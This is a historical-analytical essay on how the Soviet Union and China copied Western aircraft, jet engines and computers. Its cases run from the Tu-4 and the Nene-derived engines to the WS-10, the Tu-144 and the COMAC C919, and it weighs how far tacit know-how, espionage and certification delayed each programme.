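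Missing know-how explains only some of these faults, since the B-29 had several of them too. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, said at the 2001 presentation. The B-29 entered combat in June 1944, about 20 months after its first flight in September 1942. The Tu-4 took about as long, or slightly longer, to get from first flight to large-scale service. Having a finished example therefore seems to have saved Soviet engineers little time in making the bomber reliable. The comparison is rough because the Americans were at war and sent the B-29 into combat with many faults uncorrected.

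| Date | Tu-4 |
|---|---|
| Start | June 1945 |
| First working unit | May 1947 |
| Volume production | 1949 |
| Parity | never reached |

FAS dates full-scale production of the Tu-4 from 1947, but the aircraft was still unreliable then, and 1949 is a better date for when the factories began producing usable bombers. The CIA report *Four-Engine Aircraft Observed over Kazan* (1949), which the agency had not evaluated, describes four-engine aircraft over the city almost daily. Some were probably new bombers on test flights, since Kazan had the main factory. By 1950 the air force had nine regiments with 32 Tu-4s each, and the factories had built 847 by the time production ended in 1952.

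The Tu-4 entered service about five years after the B-29, and one of those years had passed before Stalin ordered the copy. It never equaled the best bombers of its day, because Stalin had chosen a 1944 aircraft as the target. In 1949 Tupolev's own bureau flew an experimental jet bomber with engines descended from the British Nene. American losses of B-29s in the Korean War confirmed that the Tu-4 was obsolete, and a Soviet jet bomber began to replace it in 1954.

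Copying may have saved only a few years. According to Ingenium, Soviet commanders had expected a long-range bomber of their own to enter service in the early 1950s. But that date could easily have slipped, because Project 64 lacked the equipment that Tupolev's team took from the B-29.

### What Soviet industry already knew

Soviet engineers had been learning from foreign aircraft companies for two decades. In the 1920s the German firm Junkers ran a factory at Fili, near Moscow, where Soviet staff learned to assemble aircraft from duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy. Sobolev, in *Junkers in the USSR*, judges that the arrangement held the industry back overall, because the government relied on Junkers and neglected its own development. But the methods learned at Fili helped Soviet factories produce metal aircraft, and some of the staff later became leading managers in the industry.

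In the 1930s the Soviet government bought licences for American and French engines and for three American aircraft, including the Douglas DC-3 airliner, according to Sobolev and Khazanov's *On the Eve of War*. Soviet factories built 10,565 aircraft in 1940. Hardly any other country could have found 900 suitable factories and institutes for a project like the Tu-4.

The engine shows how much these licences mattered. In 1934 the Soviet Union bought the right to build a nine-cylinder Wright engine and set up a plant at Perm, with Shvetsov as its chief designer. According to Perm Motors, the plant assembled its first engines from American parts before switching to metric parts. The plant and a second factory built 13,888 of the engines. When Tupolev needed an engine in 1945, Shvetsov had been working on Wright designs and their descendants for about eleven years.

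The industry had also converted an American aircraft to metric before. According to Miscellavia, Soviet engineers went to the Douglas factory in California from September 1936, under the DC-3 licence, to study its design and production methods. The Soviet factory then made 1,293 changes to the Douglas drawings, largely to suit metric standards and materials. Dmitry Markov, Tupolev's chief deputy on the Tu-4, had worked on the Soviet version of another American aircraft, the Vultee attack plane.

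Soviet industry still had serious weaknesses. Aleksandr Yakovlev, a designer who toured German factories in 1939, complained that Soviet designers worked in isolation and repeated mistakes others had already corrected. During the war, Soviet factories had built huge numbers of simple aircraft with largely unskilled workers, and quality tended to fall as the aircraft became more complex. For the Tu-4, hundreds of suppliers had to make parts to match a single sample, and inspectors sent back those that did not.

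The programme is strong evidence that tacit knowledge does not completely block a latecomer. Soviet engineers built the aircraft without, as far as is known, any teaching from Boeing. But Americans had taught some of them how to build airliners and engines only a decade earlier, and that training covered much of what they needed, so the Soviet industry had more to work from than a finished example.

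The Soviet Union therefore already had most of the skill needed to build metal airframes and large piston engines. It still had to learn to make pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and several new materials, and to keep up quality across a very large number of suppliers. It learned this well enough to fly the copy in two years and equip bomber regiments in four. Money and fear helped by keeping draughtsmen and machinists at work for 12 to 14 hours a day, but Soviet industry still did not produce a usable tyre in time. Four years is a fair measure only for a country that already had an aircraft industry. The process took fifteen years if counted from the Wright licence of 1934, when Shvetsov's plant was still assembling American parts.

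## Jet engines, from the Soviet Nene copy to Chinese turbofans

Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine because Shvetsov already had a similar one. No Soviet designer had a good jet engine in 1946, so the government bought some from Britain, and within three years its factories were producing a copy in quantity. China started work on a modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s and needed about 25 years to get it into regular service, although its engineers, like the Soviet ones, had complete foreign engines to take apart.

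A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out through a turbine, a wheel of blades that turns the compressor. The Rolls-Royce Nene, which the Soviet Union bought, had a centrifugal compressor, a single spinning wheel that flings air outwards. Most later engines have an axial compressor, which squeezes air through many rows of small blades. This design is harder to build because the rows have to work together.

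### Britain sells the Nene

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and smaller Derwent jet engines, along with the right to manufacture both. According to Sukhanovsky (2012), in *Klimov*, an admiring biography of the Soviet engine designer Vladimir Klimov, Stalin had doubted that anyone would be fool enough to sell his own secrets. The British government hesitated for months, then approved the sale of engines in the autumn but refused the manufacturing rights. Sukhanovsky calls the engines licensed but concedes that the two sides never properly settled the terms.

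Rolls-Royce got permission in September 1946 to sell ten Nenes and in March 1947 to sell fifteen more, according to Hansard (1948), the official record of the British Parliament. Including 30 Derwents, 55 engines left Britain between December 1946 and January 1948. Two Soviet inspectors checked final assembly, testing and packing from March to October 1947, according to a written answer in Hansard (1948). Klimov had also toured the factory and seen drawings and the machining of a compressor. Soviet workers liked to say that he dropped handkerchiefs on the floor to pick up metal shavings, but Sukhanovsky dismisses the story.

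British politicians disagreed about how much a buyer could learn from an engine. The Labour MP George Wigg said engineers had assured him that the real secret was the "know-how", and that the Russians "could not get that even if they got the engine". A junior minister, A. R. W. Low, replied that the Russians had produced an almost exact copy (Hansard, 1953). Before the sale, the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, had warned that copies might appear in as little as three to five years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the first Soviet copies were in fighters 18 months after the first shipment.

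### Making the RD-45

The first engines reached Plant 45 in Moscow at the end of 1946. Designers from several factories took them apart and finished a set of drawings in about two months. They used up six Nenes on measurement, materials analysis and long test runs. Klimov's staff named the copy the RD-45. When they suggested improvements to it, Klimov told them to change nothing until they had more experience.

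According to Sukhanovsky, the designers converted inches to millimetres easily but found it hard to decide how much each part could vary in size and how tightly it should fit its neighbour. If the fit was too loose, the engine lost performance, and if it was too tight, parts failed. Measuring a finished engine gives the size of each part but not the range of sizes that would also have worked, so the designers had to judge that range from their experience with piston engines.

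The alloy for the turbine blades was the hardest thing to reproduce, according to the test pilot Stepan Mikoyan, who trained at a factory making the Soviet copy of the Nene. Workers there told him that the British kept secret the workshops that made the alloy and machined the blades, while their own factory kept its assembly shop secret.

A turbine blade spins in gas at around a thousand degrees, and the force of the rotation slowly stretches it. British metallurgists had developed Nimonic 80 to resist this stretching. It is a nickel alloy that gains strength from tiny particles that form inside it during heat treatment. VIAM's *Heat-Resistant Alloys and Steels* (2012), a brochure from the Russian institute of aviation materials, calls it the first alloy of its kind. As with the B-29's metals, chemical analysis could not reveal the heat treatment. VIAM developed its own nickel alloys for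 the blades and discs of the first Soviet jets. In February 1953 a British minister told Parliament that the materials in the MiG-15's engines were similar to those in comparable British ones (Hansard, 1953).

Most of the other faults arose in manufacturing. The exhaust nozzle burned through until the engineers checked its proportions against the original and shortened it very slightly. The slots that held the turbine blades were too wide, which caused a high-pitched noise. The engineers had to experiment to solve both problems, but neither seems to have delayed the programme for long.

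The prototype of the MiG-15 fighter flew on 30 December 1947 with a British-made Nene. Production began in March 1948, and the first Soviet-made engines were installed around the middle of that year. According to Low, by October 1949 the MiG-15 had reached fighter squadrons and the copied engine was in quantity production. Copying the blade alloy, the part that best fits the idea of a tacit barrier, had therefore taken less than three years.

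### The VK-1 and the Soviet head start

In mid-1946, before any engines arrived, Klimov's bureau in Leningrad began designing a more powerful engine, the VK-1, from a few magazine articles and one photograph of a cutaway Nene. It revised the design after the work in Moscow. The VK-1 passed its official tests early in 1949 with a thrust of 2,700 kg, about a fifth more than the best Nene the Soviet Union had bought.

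Sukhanovsky gives two explanations for the extra thrust. Mikoyan thought that good blade material had allowed hotter gas, but veterans of the bureau said that Klimov had forbidden them to raise the temperature and had let them increase the airflow instead. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force describes larger combustion chambers, turbine blades and tailpipe, made to handle more air. This fits the veterans' account, in which the extra thrust did not require more heat-resistant metal than the Nene used.

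The new engine went into production in May 1949 with an approved life of 100 hours. The government gave Klimov a year to raise this to 250, but he needed until 1952. The MiG-15 with the VK-1 passed its official trials only on the fourth attempt, after trouble with vibration, unstable airflow and poor engine control above 6,000 metres.

British experts who examined captured parts confirmed that the MiG-15 used copies of the Nene, some with increased thrust, according to Hansard (1951). That year General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was "superior to any jet engine we have today."

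Soviet engineers had already worked on jets when the Nenes arrived. In July 1945 the government had ordered Klimov to copy the German Jumo 004 engine, and two Soviet fighters flew on copies of German engines. Klimov had produced French piston engines under licence in the 1930s, and after the war the engine factories received more than 4,500 German machine tools. Even so, most of Klimov's Leningrad designers knew only piston engines and had to take courses in jet theory.

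How much time the purchase saved is uncertain. Low put the British lead at about five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949, and thought the sale had shortened it by about two years. Critics of the sale spoke of 10 or 12 years, but Low belonged to the party that had attacked the sale and had no reason to understate the loss. In 1954 a new Soviet bomber appeared over Moscow with axial engines that seemed more powerful than Britain's best. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet Union had not needed to copy a Western engine to build them.

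### Why a modern turbofan is harder

Modern fighters and airliners use turbofans, in which a front fan sends some of the air around the hot core instead of through it. Hotter gas gives more thrust for a given size of engine, so designers have kept raising the temperature. *A History of Superalloy Metallurgy for Superalloy Metallurgists* (Sims, 1984) observed that the nickel alloys they use, known as superalloys, work closer to their melting point than any other widely sold class of metal. In the hottest engines, the gas is above the melting point of the blades.

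The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside them and out through small holes. Casting is practically the only way to make such passages, according to VIAM. A foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the passages, moulds wax around it and coats the wax with more ceramic. It then melts out the wax, pours in metal and dissolves the core. If the core shifts slightly during pouring, one wall of the blade comes out too thin. The first Soviet cast blades with cooling, in the 1960s, could work at temperatures 200 °C higher than blades made from the best forged alloy of the time.

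Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperature it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. A single-crystal blade has no such boundaries. To make one, the foundry slowly draws a mould full of molten metal out of a furnace, so that the metal solidifies from one end. Many crystals start growing there, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through to the blade. If the speed or temperature is wrong, stray crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

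A coating protects the turbine blade from the gas. On the RD-33, a Soviet fighter engine, a coating introduced in 1983 made the blades last four times as long as the standard one had, and another in 1987 multiplied that lifetime by two and a half. A copyist who got everything right except the coating could make a blade that looked the same but lasted a tenth as long.

The disc that holds the blades has to withstand enormous force without bursting. The strongest disc alloys separate into uneven patches if a large block cools slowly. Some manufacturers therefore spray the molten metal into fine powder, which freezes too fast to separate, and then press and forge the powder into a disc. A speck of dirt in the powder can start a crack thousands of flights later.

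Reverse engineering can recover much of this. An engineer can cut a blade open, measure its passages, analyse the alloy and confirm with X-rays that the blade is a single crystal. But the finished blade does not show how fast the mould left the furnace or how many blades the foundry threw away. Much of that information is in the manufacturer's records, so it is secret but not tacit, and a spy could steal it. The foundry workers' sense of what to adjust when a batch goes wrong is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

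Durability is a separate problem, because even the designer of a new engine has to run it to find out how long it lasts. *Structural changes and damage of single-crystal turbine blades during life tests* (Orlov, Nazarkin and colleagues, 2015) reports broken coating along the front edges of the blades and cracks caused by repeated heating and loading. A team that runs an engine day and night can collect 1,000 hours in six weeks, but if a blade cracks at 900 hours, the team has to change the design or the process, make new blades and start again. Running ten engines at the same time for 100 hours each would not have revealed the crack.

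Rare failures call for even more running. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, an article by Gilli and Gilli, points out that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. Suppose this means the chance per flight, *p*. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough clean flights to bring this down to 0.05, which is roughly:

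n = 3 / p

For a rate of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 flights without a failure, and for one in 100,000 it means 300,000. Only a large fleet in regular use can provide so many. A fighter with two engines can tolerate a higher failure rate in each engine. If each fails once in 1,000 flights, independently of the other, both fail on the same flight about once in a million.

### The WS-10 and its successors

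The engine institute at Shenyang, in north-east China, began the WS-10 in about 1987. One flew in a fighter in about 2002, and the design received official approval at the end of 2005. But early engines were unreliable, and the air force kept buying Russian ones. In December 2011, Saunders and Wiseman's *Buy, Build, or Steal* still described China's two most modern fighters in production, the J-10 and the J-11B, as dependent on imported Russian engines.

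The WS-10 came into regular use in the early 2010s in the twin-engined J-11B. The single-engined J-10 followed only towards the end of the decade, which is consistent with the air force waiting for evidence of reliability. According to *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021), a later version, the WS-10C, was probably also replacing Russian engines in new J-20 stealth fighters by 2021.

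Cliff rated the WS-10C as comparable to the Russian AL-31F, a 1980s design, and thought neither gave the J-20 enough power. The WS-15, which is meant to provide enough, should produce 32,000 to 40,000 pounds of thrust. Cliff reported in 2021 that it was due to enter service around 2025, and a J-20 flew with two WS-15s in 2023.

China's first large civil turbofan, the CJ-1000A, is for the C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023 with imported engines. The CJ-1000A first ran in 2018, was flying on a test aircraft by 2023 and was still uncertified for passenger service in 2025. An airline engine has to run far longer between overhauls than a fighter engine, so experience with the WS-10 is only a partial guide to the CJ-1000A's durability.

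### What delayed China

The J-11B is the best evidence that engines were unusually hard to copy. Chinese engineers built it using reverse engineering and what they had learned from assembling Russian Su-27 fighters under licence. They could reproduce the airframe, but in 2011 the aircraft still depended on Russian engines, even though China had plenty of them to examine. National poverty or a general lack of engineers would have held back the airframe as well as the engines.

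Missing process know-how is a plausible reason for the difference. Cliff cites a 2016 review by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Aeronautical Materials, who understood the steps needed to make titanium alloys resist heat but were still doing laboratory work and needed more test data. This is good evidence that codified knowledge was not enough without experience of using it. It doesn't show how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, since a foreign company's written test results could have supplied some of it.

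Digital engine controls took about as long, though they involve no foundry work. They came into use in the West in the 1980s, but the Chinese air force accepted the first Chinese-designed system only in 2003. Because electronics and software were also some 20 years late, the special difficulty of making turbine blades cannot fully explain China's delay.

China also started much further behind than the Soviet Union had. Between the break with Moscow in 1960 and the late 1970s, its aircraft industry mostly made small changes to 1950s Soviet designs. Klimov had to close a gap of about five years, whereas Shenyang had to go from engines of the VK-1's era or a little later to a modern turbofan. Some of the lag therefore comes from a lack of absorptive capacity, which includes laboratories, machine tools and trained graduates as well as tacit knowledge.

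Money was short in the 1980s and 1990s. Saunders and Wiseman point out that a developing country that pushes its aircraft industry far ahead of the rest of its economy has to divert scarce engineers and capital from other uses. The Soviet government, by contrast, gave jets top priority and let Klimov use up six of the 25 Nenes it had bought. Engineers in a poorly funded programme cast fewer trial blades and run fewer test engines, so they learn more slowly even if what they have to learn is no harder. The resulting delay is evidence of a tacit barrier only in that they lacked know-how and had to learn it.

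The years in which China chose to buy Russian engines also don't measure how hard the know-how was to absorb. Saunders and Wiseman expected problems with engines, electronics and systems integration to delay the J-20 until about 2020, but the air force had it in service in 2017, with Russian engines. The Diplomat treats the J-20's weak engines as a failing of Chinese industry, although according to Cliff the early aircraft used imported ones. An air force that can buy a working engine has little reason to risk pilots on one that may be unreliable. Buying Russian engines also slowed the WS-10's development, because Shenyang learned nothing from the flights that used them.

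The effect of organisation is harder to assess. The government reformed the military aircraft industry in the late 1990s, and a decade later Saunders and Wiseman could not tell whether the reforms had worked. In 2016 the government moved the engine makers into a separate company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China. The WS-10 was already in regular use by then, so this change cannot explain its success, though it may have helped the engine's successors.

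The delay had several causes that reinforced one another, and public records don't show how much each contributed. A lack of process know-how and test experience probably explains a good part of it, since China's industry could reproduce the rest of a modern fighter but still lacked a reliable engine. But nobody knows how long the WS-10 would have taken with generous funding from the start and no Russian engines to buy.

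### The four dates

| Date | Nene copy (RD-45) | WS-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | end of 1946 | about 1987 |
| First working unit | by mid-1948 | by about 2002 |
| Volume production | by October 1949 | early 2010s |
| Parity | about 1951, with the VK-1 | not reached by 2021 |

The Soviet parity date rests largely on Vandenberg's judgement of engines then in American service. The VK-1 was still behind the best engine under development, because British engineers had already moved on to axial designs. Both engines must have run on a test stand before they flew, so the times given for the first working units are upper limits.

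## Two airliners: the Tupolev Tu-144 and the COMAC C919

In the 1960s the Soviet Union set out to build a supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, while Britain and France were building theirs, Concorde. In 2008 China launched the C919, an ordinary short-haul jet about the size of an Airbus A320. The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) makes it. Both aircraft have carried passengers, but no foreign airline bought the Tu-144, and COMAC still cannot build a C919 without American and European parts.

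### What the spies obtained

Soviet agents were collecting Concorde documents by 1965, when French police arrested Sergei Pavlov, a Soviet official carrying plans of the landing gear and brakes. *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde*, an article on History.com, describes couriers who posed as tourists and carried microfilm in toothpaste tubes on the train to Warsaw. In 1977 the French arrested another agent, Sergei Fabiev, after decoding messages in which Moscow congratulated him on getting the complete plans for Concorde.

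The largest known haul came from an engineer in Britain with the code name Ace. Farber (2023), in *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde*, reports that Ace handed over 90,000 pages in the 1970s, including secret designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engines. The figure comes from the archive of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected. The Independent gives 900,000 pages, but that would have meant passing on about 250 pages a day for ten years, so the lower figure is easier to believe.

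The Tu-144 prototype first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, so Ace's documents arrived too late to influence the prototype. They could have helped with later versions, but by June 1973 Tupolev had already redesigned the aircraft and shown the new version in Paris.

The known thefts were of documents, not hardware. Tupolev could not get permission to buy Concorde's electronic engine control, made by the British firm Lucas, because it would also have suited military aircraft. Having the drawings of an engine did not enable Soviet factories to make it, and the Tu-144 flew with Soviet engines throughout.

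### Was it a stolen Concorde?

The Tu-144 looked so much like Concorde that Western newspapers called it "Concordski". Both had a long, thin body and a triangular wing, a shape that suits flight at twice the speed of sound. But they differed a good deal in detail. The Tu-144 was larger and slightly faster, and its prototype's wing lacked the subtle curvature of Concorde's. Tupolev's engineers tested a new wing on a converted MiG-21 fighter and used the results in the production version. They also added two small retractable wings behind the cockpit, which let the aircraft land more slowly.

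The engine intakes are the best evidence that the Tu-144 was not a straight copy of Concorde. A jet engine cannot use air that arrives faster than sound, so the intake must first slow it down, using ramps that adjust automatically to the aircraft's speed. If the air reaches the engine unevenly, the flow through the engine can break down. Tupolev's intakes were twice as long as Concorde's. Jean Rech, a French engineer on Concorde, said this was because the Soviet team wrongly believed the air needed the extra distance to even out. Tupolev later planned to shorten them by ten feet.

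Engineers who had Concorde's intake design and understood it are unlikely to have made that mistake. The Soviet engineers may have had drawings of the shorter intake without the test results showing why it worked, or they may not have had the drawings in time. Either way, the espionage was real and probably saved some effort, but the Tu-144 was largely a Soviet design.

It was also an unusual kind of catch-up, because nobody had built a supersonic airliner when the Soviet programme began in 1963. There was no experienced foreign workforce to learn from. British and French engineers were still finding out what worked, so spies could steal only what those engineers had already learned.

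### Fuel, noise and cracks

Earlier Soviet studies had concluded that a supersonic airliner's engines should, while cruising, burn no more than 1.2 kg of fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust. The only suitable engine available in time, the NK-144, burned 1.58 kg, nearly a third more. It needed its afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout supersonic cruise, while Concorde could cruise without afterburning. With the early engines, the Tu-144 had a range of about 2,500 km, too short for most routes where supersonic speed would have been worth paying for.

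Work on a better engine, the RD-36-51, began in 1964, but the designers took many years to make it economical and reliable. It eventually burned 1.22 kg of fuel per hour for each kilogram-force of thrust, which gave the last version of the Tu-144 a range of 5,330 km with a full load, compared with Concorde's 6,470 km. Passenger service had already ended by then.

The engines also made the cabin loud, at 90 to 95 decibels, and the cooling system added to the noise. People in neighbouring seats could barely talk to each other, and those two seats apart passed notes.

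The airframe had a more dangerous fault. Soviet factories machined large sections of it from single slabs of aluminium alloy, some more than 19 metres long, a method that seemed advanced at the time. Inspectors missed defects in the raw metal, and a crack starting at one could run for metres because nothing in the structure would stop it. In a 1976 laboratory test, an airframe cracked at 70 per cent of the load it was supposed to withstand in flight. Another failed in a similar way when engineers repeatedly heated and pressurised it to simulate flights.

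Making large slabs without defects, and finding the defects that remain, takes process know-how of the kind Soviet industry had also lacked when it copied the B-29's metals. But the order of the work mattered as much, because the laboratory tests that revealed the cracks took place after the aircraft had started carrying mail.

### Fifty-five passenger flights

On 3 June 1973 the second production Tu-144 broke up in flight during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. The cause is still disputed. The crew had departed from the approved display, and a French fighter photographing the aircraft may have startled them. Some of the designers later blamed weak structure, and one wrote that the load on the aircraft when it broke up was below the design limit.

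The Tu-144 began flying mail and freight between Moscow and Alma-Ata, now Almaty in Kazakhstan, on 26 December 1975, about a month before Concorde's first passenger service. It began carrying passengers on 1 November 1977. It flew only this route, about 3,100 km long, once a week in each direction, although eight aircraft were available.

Crews and mechanics recorded more than 226 failures on the Tu-144 in 102 flights, including freight flights, which totalled only 181 hours. Eighty of the failures happened in the air. On one flight in January 1978, more than 20 systems failed and an alarm siren would not switch off, so the captain had the navigator borrow a passenger's pillow and stuff it into the horn. The chief designer and two deputy ministers had to inspect the aircraft in person before each departure.

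On 23 May 1978 one of the new long-range versions caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two engineers. The Tu-144 made the last of its 55 passenger flights on 1 June. Freight flights resumed in 1979, but the new engines kept having problems, and the government cancelled the programme in 1983 after Tupolev had built 16 aircraft.

Much of this was due to haste. A government decree had set 1968 as the year of the first flight, and the prototype flew on the last day of that year. Test crews had flown about 2,340 hours before the first passengers boarded, fewer than the 3,000 that Airbus or Boeing typically needs for a conventional short-haul jet. Tupolev's bureau was also working on several bombers and other airliners. But more time might not have been enough. Alexander Poukhov, one of the Tu-144's engineers, said in 1998 that the aircraft had been 10 or 15 years ahead of what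 the country could do.

Even a reliable Tu-144 would probably have found few buyers. Concorde worked, but only the national airlines of Britain and France bought it. The Soviet Union already had an independent industry supplying its own airline with slower, cheaper jets. It lacked an airliner that airlines free to choose would buy, and a supersonic one was unlikely to meet that need.

### Fifteen years to the first C919 passengers

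COMAC chose a much easier aircraft. When it launched the C919 in 2008, Airbus and Boeing had been selling similar jets for decades, and China was already testing a smaller jet, the ARJ21, now called the C909. Development of the ARJ21 had begun in 2002, and it took 14 years to reach an airline.

COMAC originally planned to fly the C919 in 2014, but the first flight took place on 5 May 2017. The second came almost five months later, whereas Airbus had flown its A350 again after five days. COMAC had not finished the ground tests that rule out flutter, in which the passing air makes a wing or tail vibrate until it breaks. Then the carbon-fibre layers in parts of the tail began to separate. COMAC had earlier built a carbon-fibre wing but given it up for a metal one. China's regulator certified the aircraft in September 2022, China Eastern Airlines received one that December, and the C919 carried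 its first passengers on 28 May 2023.

The C919 has since flown nearly as often as an established airliner. According to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, against 3.7 for an A320. The fleet had carried 8.4 million passengers by October, COMAC's president said in *China's homegrown C919 jet carries over 8.4M passengers* (2026). These figures come from Chinese state media, but a fleet that failed as often as the Tu-144 could not keep up such a timetable.

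COMAC has fallen furthest behind in production. The company had planned to make 150 C919s a year by 2020. By the end of September 2026, nearly four years after the first delivery, it had delivered 43. Airbus delivered 74 aircraft in October 2026 alone, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026), though that number includes larger models. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* puts the 2026 fall in COMAC's deliveries at 35 per cent and links it to restricted supplies of Western engines and electronics.

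### The foreign parts

Chinese factories make the C919's body, wings and tail. Foreign companies supply most of the important systems, directly or through joint ventures in China.

| System | Foreign supplier | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP-1C engines | CFM International (US and France) | imported |
| Engine housing and thrust reverser | Nexcelle (US) | imported |
| Flight controls | Honeywell (US) | joint venture |
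| Cockpit displays | GE Aerospace (US) | joint venture |
| Communication and navigation | Collins Aerospace (US) | joint venture |
| Main landing gear | Liebherr (Germany) | joint venture |
| Wheels and brakes | Honeywell (US) | foreign supplier |

The United States can therefore stop production by refusing export licences. It suspended sales of the LEAP-1C to China in May 2025 and allowed them again in July. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department released only limited quantities of parts for COMAC, according to *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac* on the German site airliners.de. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China* cites sources who said the US government wanted to keep aircraft parts as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

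American prosecutors and the security firm CrowdStrike concluded that hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into several C919 suppliers between 2010 and 2015, including Honeywell, GE and the French engine-maker Safran, to help Chinese firms make the parts themselves. All three were still supplying the aircraft in 2026, Safran through its half of CFM. The stolen files had therefore not been enough to replace them, though this could be because a Chinese part would still need approval.

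### Why COMAC buys abroad

COMAC might buy a part abroad because Chinese firms cannot make it, because proving a new one safe would cost too much, or because foreign regulators and airlines would distrust a Chinese one. Only the first reason would be evidence of missing know-how, because the other two would apply even to a firm that could make a perfect copy.

The engine is the clearest case of a part that China was unable to supply, since its own CJ-1000A was still uncertified in 2025. China can presumably make computerised flight controls in some form, though, since it builds fighters that rely on them. Michelin supplies the tyres, but since 2025 airlines have been able to fit Chinese ones instead.

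Safety is hard to prove because the standard is so high. European and American rules allow a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by flying, a maker would need three billion hours without such a failure, by the rule of thumb used earlier for engine failures, *n* = 3 / *p*. The 43 C919s, at 6.5 hours a day each, fly about 100,000 hours a year, so they would take some 30,000 years.

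Regulators rely on laboratory tests, analysis of every way a part could fail, and records of how the maker designed and checked it. A supplier that has already done this for another aircraft can reuse much of the work. The LEAP-1C, for example, shares a certificate with an engine used on the Airbus A320neo. A Chinese supplier would have to produce the evidence from scratch, and its engineers would have to learn what regulators find convincing.

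Foreign acceptance matters only if COMAC wants to export the aircraft. CAPA points out that demand from Chinese airlines could sustain production, but replacing foreign systems with Chinese ones might make the aircraft harder to sell elsewhere. Some Chinese engineers already think easier acceptance abroad doesn't justify relying on foreign systems. In May 2026 Zhang Yanzhong, a former chief scientist of the state aircraft group AVIC, called for a national programme to secure parts such as the flight controls.

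An embargo could show which reason matters most, since a country that can make a part and needs no foreign approval should be able to switch to it quickly. The 2025 suspension lasted about two months, which was too short to tell. The drop in deliveries in 2026 suggests that COMAC had few approved substitutes ready, but it does not show whether this was because nobody could make them or because nobody had yet proved them safe.

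### Waiting for Europe

Most foreign airlines and leasing companies want approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or its American counterpart before they will consider the C919. COMAC had hoped for European approval by the end of 2025. In spring 2025, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said only two of the agency's four years of work with COMAC had been productive. He expected approval between 2028 and 2031. A comparable review takes about six months for a well-known Western manufacturer.

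European pilots test-flew the C919 in Shanghai around the start of 2026. By July they had almost finished and had found no major hardware risks, according to sources quoted by Chen (2026) in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, but the aircraft still had no approval date. The oldest C919s were also going through their first deep maintenance checks, which should provide evidence of how well the aircraft lasts (Chen, 2026, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*).

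Politics may also play a part. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that China was holding up deliveries of Airbus aircraft because Europe was slow to approve the C919. Guillermet said approval was taking time because the agency had no long relationship with COMAC and had to examine how the whole design fitted together. Some of the wait therefore comes from COMAC being a newcomer, and would occur even if its engineers were as good as Airbus's.

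Meanwhile, the C919 has begun to fly abroad on a small scale. China Daily's *C919 prepares for 1st regular intl flight* (2026) announced its first scheduled international service, which began in August 2026 between Beijing and Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. Industry experts told the newspaper that the route would help build confidence in the aircraft overseas.

### Does assembly count as catching up?

Airbus and Boeing don't make their own engines either, and they buy many other systems from the same companies as COMAC. An airliner manufacturer must itself know how to design the airframe, make other firms' equipment work together, prove the aircraft safe, build it in quantity and keep it flying for decades. COMAC has learned the first two well enough for airlines to fly the C919 daily, and it has satisfied China's regulator. It has not yet satisfied Europe's or reached its planned output.

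| Date | Tu-144 | C919 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1963 | 2008 |
| First working unit | December 1968 | May 2017 |
| Volume production | never | far below plan in 2026 |
| Parity | never | not reached by late 2026 |

How far the C919 lags depends on which part of it you measure. Analysts compare its design to the original A320, which Airbus first delivered in 1988, 34 years before the first C919 delivery. China did not start work on the C919 until 20 years into that period. The engine is from the current generation only because COMAC bought it.

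Buying foreign systems was a sensible way for COMAC to learn how to make an airliner. The C919 would probably have flown later, or not at all, if COMAC had waited for Chinese engines and controls. The aircraft counts as catching up in airframes and assembly, but not in engines. It has not made China independent either, because COMAC, unlike Airbus, cannot count on receiving its American parts.

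## Soviet-bloc copies of Western computers and chips

COMAC could spend 15 years on a jet much like the A320 and still find customers because airliners change slowly, but computers went out of date much faster. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies copied the large computers of IBM, the American company that dominated the market, and later American chips. They delivered working versions of many of these products, but typically four to eight years after the originals, when American firms were usually selling something better.

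### Why the planners chose IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes (large general-purpose computers) that differed in size and price but could run the same programs. Most Soviet computers could not run each other's programs, and users had to write much of their own software.

Soviet designers were good. Their BESM-6, first switched on in 1968, was about half as fast as the fastest American machines, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history. But Soviet factories built only about 350 of them over the next 20 years. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had 5,500 working computers, and the United States had 62,500.

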